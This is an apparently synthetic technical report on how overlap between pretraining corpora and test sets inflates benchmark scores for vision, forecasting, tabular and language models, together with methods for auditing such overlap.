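# Testing how far pretrained models generalise when their training data and test data come from the same sources

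## Why a test from public data may no longer be out of distribution

Generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers on inputs that were absent from its training data. Researchers measure it by fitting the model on one part of a labelled dataset and scoring it on a test set that they kept back. Keeping the two parts separate is usually easy when a model learns from one curated dataset. Large pretrained models are harder to test because their developers first train them on a very broad collection of text, images or measurements, before anyone has a particular task in mind, and gather most of that collection from the public internet and public archives. Test builders use much the same sources, so the collection may already contain a test item or many items like it. A good score may then come more from recall, or from training on similar cases, than from generalisation.

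In this report, a model's pretraining corpus is all the data it learned from before the test, including data from later training stages. A corpus is open if outsiders can search it and closed if they cannot. Overlap, which much of the literature calls "contamination", is any way in which the corpus already represents the test data.

### Tests built to differ from a named training set

In the textbook case, training and test data follow the same probability distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write P_tr(X, Y) for the training distribution and P_te(X, Y) for the test distribution, where X is an input, such as a picture, and Y is the correct answer, such as the name of the object in it. If P_tr = P_te, as when one dataset is shuffled and split at random, a model with a low average error on a large training set will usually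 have a low error on the test set too. If P_tr ≠ P_te, the test is out of distribution (OOD), and low training error is much weaker evidence of low test error, because the model may have learned patterns that hold only in the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives the example of medical systems that learn from one hospital's data and then fail at other hospitals.

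Data are out of distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training set, so the label can become inaccurate when the training set changes. An OOD test must still have something in common with the training data because, as Yu and colleagues point out, no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to what it learned from. Test-builders usually keep the task fixed and change the domain, which is a kind of data defined by its source and how it was collected, such as sketches or daily counts of Wikipedia page views. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that domains are often hard to define numerically, though photographs and drawings separate fairly well.

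When a dataset has several labelled domains, researchers usually train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each domain has been left out once. PACS, a collection of pictures in seven classes, has four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. With ordinary training and no special technique for handling the shift between domains, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 97.8% accuracy on photos, 88.1% on art paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons when each was the domain left out.

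A hidden domain can leak into a model through the researcher's choices as well as through the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept results as valid benchmarking if the researcher chose the model's settings, such as how fast it learns, by accuracy on the hidden domain. In one of their alternatives, the researcher tries each candidate setting by holding out each training domain in turn, training on the others, and averaging the accuracies on the held-out domains. The researcher then retrains on all the training domains with the setting that had the best average, and only then tests on the hidden domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, is stricter still and counts even looking through the hidden domain before choosing settings as a leak.

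The same idea works on a larger scale with one fixed training set. For about a decade that set was ImageNet, which has roughly 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its makers told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so a test could use the kinds of image they had excluded. For *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, limited the results to black and white, and cleaned them by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Sketch, has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet, ranked the correct class first for 12% of them. A year later, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) released ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes,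 including paintings, origami, embroidery and toys, mostly from Flickr. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified 7.9% of ImageNet's own pictures of those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

Both test sets were valid out-of-distribution tests for a model trained only on ImageNet. Its training data contained hardly any drawings, so any success it had on drawings came from what it had learned from photographs. But both test sets also came from the public web.

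### What web-scale pretraining changed

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million images and their accompanying text to judge which text belongs to which image. CLIP can classify a picture without specific training on the classes. The user turns each class name into a short caption, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP converts the captions and the picture into vectors and chooses the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) called this zero-shot transfer. In computer vision, "zero-shot" had usually meant recognising categories of object absent from training, but the paper used it more broadly for tests on any dataset or task for which the model received no specific training. A test can meet this broader definition even if the training corpus happened to include material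 from the test.

CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled images. On seven shifted test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under the shift. The test sets had not changed, but CLIP was trained on a large collection of web images that included drawings, so sketches may no longer have been out of distribution.

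OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, as a substitute. They first removed near-duplicates, which left 200 million images. They then labelled images by hand as natural, rendition (such as a drawing) or ambiguous, trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labels, and set a threshold at which 98% of the images classified as renditions are renditions. At this threshold, at least 7.9% of the reduced collection, some 16 million images, consists of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet, or about 5,000 images. A looser threshold gives 13.9% for the collection and 1.2% for ImageNet. By either measure, ImageNet-R is far from ImageNet, but a model trained on LAION has been trained on millions of images in the same styles as ImageNet-R.

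The researchers who built the tests and the model knew about these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion Instagram images could help on ImageNet-R, but discounted the result because Instagram has renditions and ImageNet excludes them. Radford and colleagues warned in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations if pretraining and test data share them. Yu and colleagues have since asked what should count as a distribution shift for a pretrained model. They answer that a drop in the model's score may reflect the distance between the test data and everything the model learned from, including its pretraining data, rather than the distance to the last named training set.

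The same concern applies to the leave-one-out tests. The PACS figures above come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the model had already learned from photos even when "photo" was the held-out domain. This may explain why accuracy is highest on photos, but photos may also be easier to classify, and we cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone which explanation is right. Researchers can remove the doubt by training every model from scratch, which Yu and colleagues describe as pure and accurate but expensive.

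CLIP gave the clearest early sign that performance depended heavily on what the training data covered. It was good at reading digitally rendered text, which is common in its corpus, but it got 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, worse than a linear classifier on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the corpus and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little about the brittle generalisation of deep learning and instead relies on its corpus being so large and varied that all data will effectively be in distribution, which they called "a naive assumption".

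High OOD scores also need careful interpretation when the data are tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares nine pretrained models on three datasets with social, geographic or label shifts. All nine performed worse under the shift. Models trained on real tables scored higher on the shifted data than those trained on synthetic tables, but their scores fell by about as much. Their lead seems to carry over from a better fit to the original distribution, though three datasets are too few to support a further conclusion.

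### Four levels of overlap

Overlap between training and test data takes many forms, from copied test items to training text that only covers the same topics. The differences matter because each kind of overlap undermines a different claim about the model.

| Overlap | Example | Claim it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The corpus contains a logic puzzle from the test, word for word | The model solved this item |
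| Semantic duplicate | The test asks for a function that flattens a nested list; the corpus has one under another description | The model found a method nobody had given it |
| Same domain or source | The test uses January's Wikipedia page views; the corpus has years of earlier ones | The model copes with a new kind of data |
| Related data from the same period | The test asks for a forecast of clothing sales in spring 2020; the corpus has news from that spring | The model predicts events from what came before them |

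An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test item verbatim, apart from formatting. Exact duplicates still get into training data despite filtering. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in a dataset used to train Olmo 3, a language model whose training corpus is public. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error, which would have gone unnoticed if the corpus were closed.

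A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In the list-flattening pair in the table, which comes from the same study, the benchmark's solution works through a stack of unfinished lists in a loop, while the version in the corpus calls itself on every inner list. Although the two share hardly any text, a programmer who understood one could write the other. A model that does so has shown that it can apply a known method to a restated problem, but not that it would have found the method unaided.

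Domain overlap means that the training corpus contains data of the same kind as the test but no copy of any test item, even reworded. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested forecasting models on Wikipedia page views recorded after the models' release, which no training corpus could have contained. An audit for copies would find none, but earlier page views make up most of the training corpus of TimesFM, Google's pretrained forecaster, according to its developers.

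*Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much it matters whether training data contains copies of the test items or only material from the same domain. The experiment continued the training of LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model, on material related to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model initially scored 43.0%. Training on the benchmark's auxiliary practice questions, without the test items, raised this to 51.6%. Adding the test items, their prompts and other benchmarks' data raised it to 96.3%, compared with 64.5% for a model nine times its size that had no such extra training. The 8.6-point gain from practice questions did not reflect a general improvement, because the same training lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 13.0% to 2.4%. Zhou and colleagues describe their settings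 as extreme. In a real corpus, the same questions would be mixed with trillions of words of other text, and each would presumably have a smaller effect.

Overlap in time matters mainly for forecasts and questions about events. Mucsányi and colleagues imagine a model of loungewear sales that extrapolates well until the national Covid lockdowns, then fails. A model trained on news from that spring could "predict" the jump in sales even if its corpus contained no sales figures, so searching the corpus for the test series would not reveal the overlap. Only splitting the training and test data by date removes this kind of overlap, and the domain would still be just as familiar to the model.

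### What familiar items add to a score

Some arithmetic makes the effect on a benchmark concrete. Familiarity is how well the pretraining corpus covers a test item or domain. It comes in degrees, and anyone who measures it has to state the score they use, but for the moment let every item be either familiar or not. If q is the share of familiar items, then

reported accuracy = q × (accuracy on familiar items) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on the rest).

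If a model has an accuracy of 0.9 on familiar items and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones, it will score 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 on a benchmark where the share of familiar items, q, is 0.4. If only a tenth of the cases in deployment are familiar, its accuracy there will be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. The 12-point drop comes entirely from the change in q, since the model's accuracy on each kind of item stays the same. In general, the benchmark overstates accuracy in deployment by the difference between the two values of q times the difference between the two accuracies, which here is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If none of the deployment cases were familiar, the overstatement would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points.

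Rankings can also be misleading, because q depends on the training corpus as well as the test. Suppose a second model is trained on a narrower corpus, so that only a tenth of the same benchmark is familiar. If it answers 0.9 of the familiar items and 0.55 of the others correctly, it scores 0.585. It ranks below the first model, although it is equally good on familiar items and better on unfamiliar ones.

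Overlap between pretraining and test data may not matter if the model works. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that almost nothing a pretrained model does is safely zero-shot, because its whole pretraining dataset is part of its development. But they add that a face-recognition system that had learned from everyone alive would never need to generalise to a new face. The formula partly supports their point, since 0.66 is the right figure to expect if q is also 0.4 in deployment. The figure is misleading when used as evidence of generalisation, or when applied to a setting that the public record covers less well, such as a hospital's private files. The inputs are also not the only thing that can shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals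 or the manner of interaction change.

The usual remedy is to delete the copies and score the model again. This removes only the exact duplicates' contribution to q. If 2 of every 100 test items are copies and another 38 are familiar in some other way, deleting the copies leaves 38 familiar items out of 98. q falls from 0.40 to 0.39, and the benchmark score falls from 0.66 to 0.655. An auditor who relied on this check alone would report an inflation of half a percentage point, when the true inflation is 16 points.

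A study led by Mayilvahanan removed the LAION images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and four other test sets. CLIP models trained on the remaining images still did well, which seemed to show that CLIP's accuracy did not come from training on images similar to the test images. A later study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection was still renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. When they retrained CLIP on natural images alone, its accuracy on renditions fell sharply.

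The formula can also overstate the effect of overlap, because familiar items may be easier for reasons unrelated to the corpus, as pictures of common objects are likely to be. Researchers who doubt a score therefore need several kinds of evidence. They can trace where the test data came from, which often reveals a shared source before anyone runs a model. They can also search the corpus for copies and paraphrases, or look for indirect signs of them if the corpus is closed. Splitting the test by familiarity then gives an estimate of how many points the overlap adds. To test directly whether overlap raises the score, they have to hold data out, either by retraining without the domain in question or by waiting for data recorded after the model's release. If the public record covers everything they could collect, they can generate test data that it does not contain.

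## Tracing where the test data came from

In a source audit, researchers check whether a test dataset and a model's pretraining corpus have a common origin. They need the documentation and, ideally, the data. Audits are most practical for models that forecast time series or make predictions from tables, because the developers of these models often list the datasets they trained on. The procedure has three steps:

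1. List every dataset in the test and in the corpus, and find its original publisher, such as the grid operator or hospital that first released the figures.
2. Follow each dataset through every archive that redistributed it. Note any change of name, units or time interval, and any rows, columns or series that someone dropped.
3. Where two datasets might share an origin, compare the numbers themselves.

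The numbers themselves have to be compared because dataset names can mislead. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, found two archives that each hold a dataset of car rides from 2015 and cite the same source. One contains Uber's rides and the other Lyft's, so matching by name would wrongly count them as duplicates. It would also miss real duplicates, because archives often rename and transform the datasets they copy.

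The comparison has to allow for those transformations. Suppose an archive holds a copy yₜ = a·xₜ + b of a series xₜ, where a is a change of units and b is a shift. The correlation between the two series is 1 for any positive a, so an auditor can recognise the copy without knowing the units. If the copy is hourly and the original has a reading every five minutes, the auditor first averages the original over each hour. A correlation of 0.95 is much weaker evidence of copying, since separate weather records from neighbouring cities are also similar.

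### The history of 401 forecasting datasets

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasting models published at leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. They identified 401 datasets and recorded whether each model's developers had used them as pretraining data, train/test data or zero-shot data. Developers used pretraining data only for the initial training. They split train/test data by date, using the earlier part for further training and the later part for testing. They used zero-shot data only for testing.

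Each team had selected different datasets, and no dataset had been kept for testing by all of them. Only 6% of the datasets, about 24, had never been used in any model's pretraining or further training. Only those could be used to compare all 22 models zero-shot. More datasets are available for comparing two models, since they only need to be absent from those two models' training data.

Electricity datasets can be hard to trace because they are reused for different purposes and under different names. Australian Electricity Demand is a dataset in the Monash archive, a widely used collection of time series. It was used to pretrain Lag-Llama and Timer, for train/test evaluation of Moirai, and as a zero-shot test of Chronos and TimesFM. The archive also holds a subset of the same data under another name, with every value divided by 1,000. A different dataset, ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014,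 appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. A team could train on "Electricity" and test on "ECL" without realising that they are the same dataset.

The solar data took several routes from one original provider:

| Where the data appear | Area | Time between readings | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos's corpus | All US states | 5 minutes, 1 hour | Pretraining |
| Monash archive | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 week | Pretraining of Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers |
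| GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week | Testing |

Chronos's developers got their solar data directly from the provider. GIFT-Eval's developers took the Alabama series from a repository made for LSTNet, an older forecasting model whose developers had used the same provider. The Chronos corpus therefore almost certainly includes the GIFT-Eval series, but readers can't see the connection from either dataset's immediate source. The developers of two later models, TiRex and Toto, noticed the problem and left the solar data out of training as a precaution. TiRex's developers said it was hard to verify whether the copies were identical. Sundial's developers said they had removed all overlaps with GIFT-Eval, but they did not list what they removed, so outsiders cannot check.

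Developers' papers may not make clear what a model was trained on. Meyer and colleagues sometimes had to read appendices and source code to find out. They found that a dataset of hourly traffic seems to be in both TimesFM's pretraining data and the benchmark on which its developers reported results.

### Cases in which leakage improved the scores

Meyer and colleagues collected several cases in which researchers had tested forecasting models on their own training data, and they report improvements of over 50%. In one case, the makers of a benchmark unknowingly included three datasets that developers had already used to pretrain some of the models. On these datasets, the models with leakage had mean squared errors "47% - 184% lower" than the best model without it. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so these figures presumably state how much higher the error of the best model without leakage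 was, which would make the errors of the models with leakage 32% to 65% lower. On the other datasets, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

Another benchmark included Spanish energy data that were also in the pretraining corpora of the models it tested. Chronos had a percentage error of 4.9, against 8.1 for the best model without pretraining. This 40% reduction is harder to interpret, because Chronos may also be the better forecaster and there was no version of it pretrained without the Spanish data.

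GIFT-Eval did make such a comparison, between a new version of Moirai trained on a corpus that had no overlap with the test data and the published version, whose corpus included 0.1% of the test data. In the results that Meyer and colleagues summarise, the average percentage error of the version with leakage was lower by 8 points on short forecasts, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. By model size, the advantage was 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium-sized one and 34 for the large one, which suggests that larger models retain more of their training data. On five-minute traffic data from Seattle, the large model's error on medium-length forecasts was 33% with leakage and 85% without.

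The direction of the effect is more certain than the averages. The averages rest on four datasets, and six pairs of results for one dataset recur under another, which looks like a copying error. A single pair of results accounts for about a third of the long-forecast average. The two corpora may also have differed in more than the leaked data, so the test does not cleanly isolate the effect of leakage. On one set of taxi data, the version with leakage did worse on medium-length forecasts at all three model sizes.

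### Leakage through correlated series

As in the earlier example of loungewear sales, related data from the test period can help a model even if it never trained on the test series. Suppose a model trains on the DAX, the German stock index, through the crash and partial recovery of early 2020. If researchers then test it on the S&P 500, the American index, over the same weeks, it can reproduce the shape it learned from the DAX, because the pandemic moved both markets together.

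As a precaution, forecasters usually train a model on the earlier part of a series and test it on the later part. This is enough when the model learns from one series, but when it learns from thousands, every training series, including those on other subjects, has to end before the test period begins.

Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) measured the effect with Madrid transport data, in an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe. They trained two models on bus, road and train figures, withholding all metro figures. One model's training data stopped before the metro test period, while the other's ran to the end of it. The mean absolute error on the metro was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, a reduction of 43%. Almost all the training series moved closely with the metro, so the effect should be much smaller in an ordinary corpus.

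Meyer and colleagues therefore tried a more diluted mixture. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series. Seven were other stock indices, including the DAX and the Dow Jones, and the rest were unrelated data such as tourism figures. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran to December 2020. Neither version included the S&P 500. The stock data from the test period amounted to about 1,600 of 205,000 observations.

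They trained each version ten times with different random seeds. Up to the start of May 2020, the average error was about 12% lower with the overlapping stock data (190 points) than without it (217), and the overlap helped in eight of the ten runs. After that, the averages were nearly equal, at 108.7 with the overlap and 108.3 without. This fits the explanation that the model had learned about the crash in particular, though the ten runs cover only one crash and one test index.

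The experiment also doesn't show exactly what the model learned. The stock data began in 2015 or 2016, so the version without overlap had never trained on a crash of this size. Some of the gain may have come from learning what a crash looks like, which is legitimate, rather than from the overlap itself. A third version, trained on data from the 2008 crash but nothing from 2020, could separate the two explanations.

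This kind of leakage is possible in many public collections. In the Monash archive, the test period for Melbourne pedestrian counts is at the end of April 2020, and a Melbourne weather dataset runs from 2010 to 2021. The corpora of Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto include both datasets. Rain presumably affects how many people walk, but nobody has measured whether the weather data improve these models' forecasts of the counts.

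Researchers also differ on whether versions of the same data at different time intervals count as one dataset. Some developers treat hourly and daily versions as practically independent. Meyer and colleagues disagree because the two versions have the same trends and seasons and correlate closely on the dates they share. If they are right, a team that trained on hourly solar output and tested on daily output from the same panels would have a leak, even if no number in one file appeared in the other.

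### Audits of models for tables

Tables often have no dates to line up, so auditors can compare them row by row instead. Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues (2026) did this in *FlexTab* to find out how many of their 158 evaluation tables were in their model's training corpus, which contained about 300,000 tables from public sources. The corpus is closed, so only its owners could run the search.

They first computed a fingerprint for each row. A hash function h turns the text of any cell into a 64-bit number, and the same text always gives the same number. The fingerprint of a row with cells c₁, …, cₖ is the sum

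F = h(c₁) + h(c₂) + … + h(cₖ) (mod 2⁶⁴).

The order of the cells does not affect the sum, so the method still works if the columns are in a different order. It also ignores column names. Polewczyk and colleagues compared only tables with the same number of columns, and flagged an evaluation table if at least 10% of its rows matched rows in one training table. This flagged 8 of the 158 evaluation tables. But the fingerprints no longer match if a copy has "34.0" where the original has "34", or if it lacks one column.

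Their second, more tolerant method used a neural network to turn each table into a vector, and estimated how much two tables overlap from the similarity of their vectors. By this estimate, almost every evaluation table overlapped by more than half with some training table. Most of these matches were false, often because large tables of numbers share many values by chance. The researchers passed the three closest matches for each evaluation table to Claude Opus 4.6, then checked by hand every pair it classified as real. They confirmed 48 pairs, which raised the number of affected evaluation tables from 8 to 25, or 16%. In nine of the pairs, the training table lacked the column that the tested model has to predict. The count of 25 is a minimum, since nobody checked the matches that Claude rejected.

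The overlap had little visible effect on FlexTab's scores. Polewczyk and colleagues compared FlexTab with TabPFNv2.6, which cannot have trained on any of the real tables because its developers used only synthetic ones. On the mostly numerical benchmarks, FlexTab's median score was 0.2% behind TabPFNv2.6 on tables without overlap and 0.3% behind on tables with it. If training on the test tables had helped, FlexTab should have done relatively better on them. Two statistical tests found no significant difference between the groups, but a third, which is more sensitive to extreme values, found one.

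An audit of medical and biological data had a similar outcome. In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 94 tasks and compared their sources with the training lists of the models that had learned from real tables. They counted a shared source as an overlap even if the columns or the quantity to predict differed. Fifteen tasks overlapped with at least one model's training data. Eleven overlapped with iLTM's, six with HyperFast's, and one each with TabDPT's and RealTabPFNv2.5's.

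Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues then recomputed the rankings on the other 79 tasks. Four of the top five models by average rank stayed in the top five. TabDPT rose from fifth to joint first, and iLTM rose from seventh to sixth, even though the exclusion had removed all 11 tasks that iLTM had trained on. If overlap had been inflating iLTM's position, it should have fallen. The changes probably have more to do with which tasks remained than with overlap. There were no statistically significant differences among the top ten models, so removing any 15 tasks might reorder them. Recomputing the rankings many times, each time with 15 random tasks removed, would show how much movement to expect by chance.

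Overlap seems to matter less here than in forecasting, plausibly because of how the models are trained. A forecasting model is pretrained on the same task it is tested on, continuing a series. FlexTab's training procedure picks a random column to predict each time, uses only some of the rows and columns, and returns to any one table only a few times, so the model may never be trained on the benchmark's exact prediction task. The evidence is still limited, because each audit had only a few overlapping tables.

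### Why shared tests run out

Each of these teams had good reasons to train on as much public data as it could find. Together, their choices use up the tests. If D is the set of all public datasets and T₁, …, Tₙ are the sets that n teams trained on, then the datasets on which anyone can fairly compare all n models are

D \ (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ),

that is, everything in D that is in none of the training sets. Each new model can only shrink this remainder. No single team has to be greedy for it to nearly vanish. If 22 teams each trained on a random 12% of the datasets, the share left over would be 0.88²², or 6%, the same figure that Meyer and colleagues found. Real teams do not choose at random, but the arithmetic shows how quickly modest choices add up.

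The size of the remainder matters because rankings depend on the choice of datasets. Meyer and colleagues cite a study by Roque and colleagues (2025) in which 46% of the forecasting models could each be made to look best by carefully choosing four test datasets. New benchmarks have helped little because most reuse older datasets, as Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out. Their benchmark, TIME, has 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, from sources such as government portals and industrial partners. That makes overlap less likely, but some of the data were already public, and any team can now add the published datasets to its next training corpus.

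Developers can instead clean their training data, but they can only clean it against tests they have in mind. Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-TabPFN*, took a model trained on synthetic tables and trained it further on 71 real ones. They planned to test it on 29 datasets from a collection called the AutoML Benchmark, and screened the training tables in five ways:

- They accepted only tables with more than 10,000 rows, because all their test tables were smaller.
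- They compared dataset IDs, names and dimensions.
- They compared the names of the columns.
- They compared hashes of rows and columns.
- They read the descriptions of the datasets, to exclude any that shared a source with a test table.

The procedure is thorough, and the last check matters because a small test table can be a sample from a large training table. But it covers only those 29 tests. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared the published training lists of Real-TabPFN and another model, TabDPT, with its own 21 lending datasets. Real-TabPFN's list included a complete vehicle-loan dataset. TabDPT's included reduced versions of two others, one cut from 150,000 rows to 16,714 and listed under a generic name. TabDPT's developers had also removed overlapping data, but they checked against different benchmarks. German Credit,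 a well-known lending dataset, was absent from their training data only because it belonged to one of those benchmarks.

As in the other audits of tables, Baesens and colleagues saw no benefit from the overlap. TabDPT's average rank among 33 methods was 13.0 on the two datasets it had trained on and 12.5 on the other twelve of the same type. Real-TabPFN had a close control, the same model before it was trained on real tables. On the vehicle loans, the two versions scored 0.6277 and 0.6279, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers say they cannot rule out an effect, since only three datasets overlapped.

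Garg's team had kept the AutoML Benchmark out of its training data, but Arazi, Shapira and Reichart (2025), in *TabSTAR*, trained their model on all of it. Their 350 training datasets also included everything in three other standard collections, with duplicates removed. They wanted to test the model on tables that contain text, which these collections mostly lack, so training on them did not compromise that test. However, nobody can now use the AutoML Benchmark for a zero-shot comparison of TabSTAR with Real-TabPFN. The lending benchmark would be compromised too, because TabSTAR's training list includes at least four datasets that match ones in that benchmark in both subject and exact number of rows, such as a home-credit dataset with 307,511 rows.

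Arazi and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They divided their 50 test datasets into five groups of ten and trained five versions of TabSTAR, each on the 350 datasets and four of the groups, so that one version had not trained on each test dataset. They have released several of these versions for others to use. Each extra version requires another pretraining run, which is practical for a model that trains in under 48 hours on one graphics processor, but much less so for a large language model.

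## Searching a text corpus for copies and paraphrases

An auditor of text has to decide how much shared wording or meaning makes a training text a copy of a test item, usually without columns to fingerprint or dates to compare.

An invented test item, modelled on the short Python exercises in the MBPP benchmark, might read "Write a function that checks two lists and returns true if any element appears in both of them." The corpus might contain three texts like it: an exact copy, an edited copy with "gives" in place of "returns", and a reworded exercise, "Given two collections, produce a new list of everything they have in common." The reworded exercise is a semantic duplicate, since anyone who can solve it can solve the test item by checking whether the new list is empty.

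### Matching words and characters

An n-gram search takes every run of n consecutive words in the test item and looks for each one in the corpus. Thirteen words is the most common length. The 18-word example contains six 13-word runs, and the search flags any training text that contains at least one of them. It finds the exact copy even in the middle of a long web page. It misses the reworded exercise, and it also misses the edited copy because the changed word, the ninth, is in all six runs.

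Searching for shorter runs can find more heavily edited copies. With n = 8, three of the eleven runs avoid the ninth word, so the search would find the edited copy. But one of those three is "Write a function that checks two lists and", which could begin many unrelated exercises. Developers have not agreed on a length. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the published reports on nine models and found lengths from 10 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a search by meaning, and it did not name the method.

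*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a thorough audit of this kind, done to check whether leaked test items explained the benefit of a method for selecting training data. The researchers took 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks and deleted every row of a 630-million-row corpus that shared a 13-word run with any of them. This removed 0.13% of the rows, and they trained a new 1.34-billion-parameter model on the rest. They concluded that they had ruled out contamination. That seems right for copies, but the filter would have missed paraphrases.

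A substring search works on characters instead of words. For Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, the unit was a piece of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word. They scored a test item by the share of its pieces that occur anywhere in the corpus:

η = (number of pieces found in the corpus) / (number of pieces in the item).

They called an item clean if η was below 20%, suspicious if it was at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it was 80% or more. The example yields nine pieces. Replacing "returns" with "gives" stops all nine from matching, so η = 0. The search is case-sensitive, so writing "True" with a capital T stops eight of them from matching, and the item would count as clean with η = 11%. Some real items are too short for either method, such as the MBPP task "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere.", which has 10 words and 48 characters.

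Within these limits, the method raises few false alarms. Xu and colleagues searched for 24 benchmarks in several corpora and used a language model to sort the dirty items. Only 1–3% were false alarms, mostly very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated dialogue. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte corpus of filtered web text, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty, as were 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. In 83% of the dirty cases in this corpus, the right answer appeared alongside the question in the benchmark's own format. New tests soon become contaminated too. AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was absent from the older corpora, but three of its problems were in a web crawl from January 2025.

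MinHash compares texts as wholes. It first reduces each text to a set of short phrases, for example all its three-word runs. The Jaccard similarity of two such sets A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of phrases they share divided by the number in either. Computing this for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function assigns each phrase a number that is effectively random, and the program stores only the smallest number for each text. Any phrase in the union is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two stored numbers match exactly when that phrase is in both sets. They therefore match with probability J. With 128 different hash functions, the share of matches estimates a J of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.035.

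The example has 16 three-word runs. The edited copy shares 13 of them, and the two texts together contain 19 distinct runs, so J = 13/19, or 0.68, and a search with the common threshold of 0.8 misses it. If the editor had changed the last word instead, J would be 15/17, or 0.88, and the search would find it. A lower threshold would catch both, but it would also match exercises that use the same template for different tasks. A difference in length is a bigger problem. If a web page with 800 three-word runs quotes the test item in full, J is 16/800, or 0.02. MinHash is therefore poor at finding a test item inside a longer document, though it is good at finding near-identical documents.

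### Matching meaning

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, offer a compromise between exact matching and a search by meaning. Their program represents each word as a vector and looks for phrases in which every word is close to its counterpart in the query, allowing for a few added or missing words. It builds the phrase up one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. If cᵢ is the similarity between the i-th words of two phrases of equal length, the similarity of the phrases is

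1 − log_β(Σᵢ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000.

Because β is so large, the score depends mostly on the worst-matching pair of words. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62, close to the 0.63 for "gold" and "bronze", even though "medal" and "medals" score 0.85. The program searched 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in under 0.3 seconds and found contaminated benchmark items that exact searches had missed. It should work well when a copy replaces "returns" with "gives". But it follows the word order of the query, so it would probably miss an exercise rewritten with a different sentence structure.

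To find such exercises, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, u·v / (|u||v|). A high cosine similarity shows that two texts are about similar things, but not that solving one is enough to solve the other. An exercise on merging two lists, for instance, would also be close to the example. A language model therefore has to read the closest matches and judge each pair.

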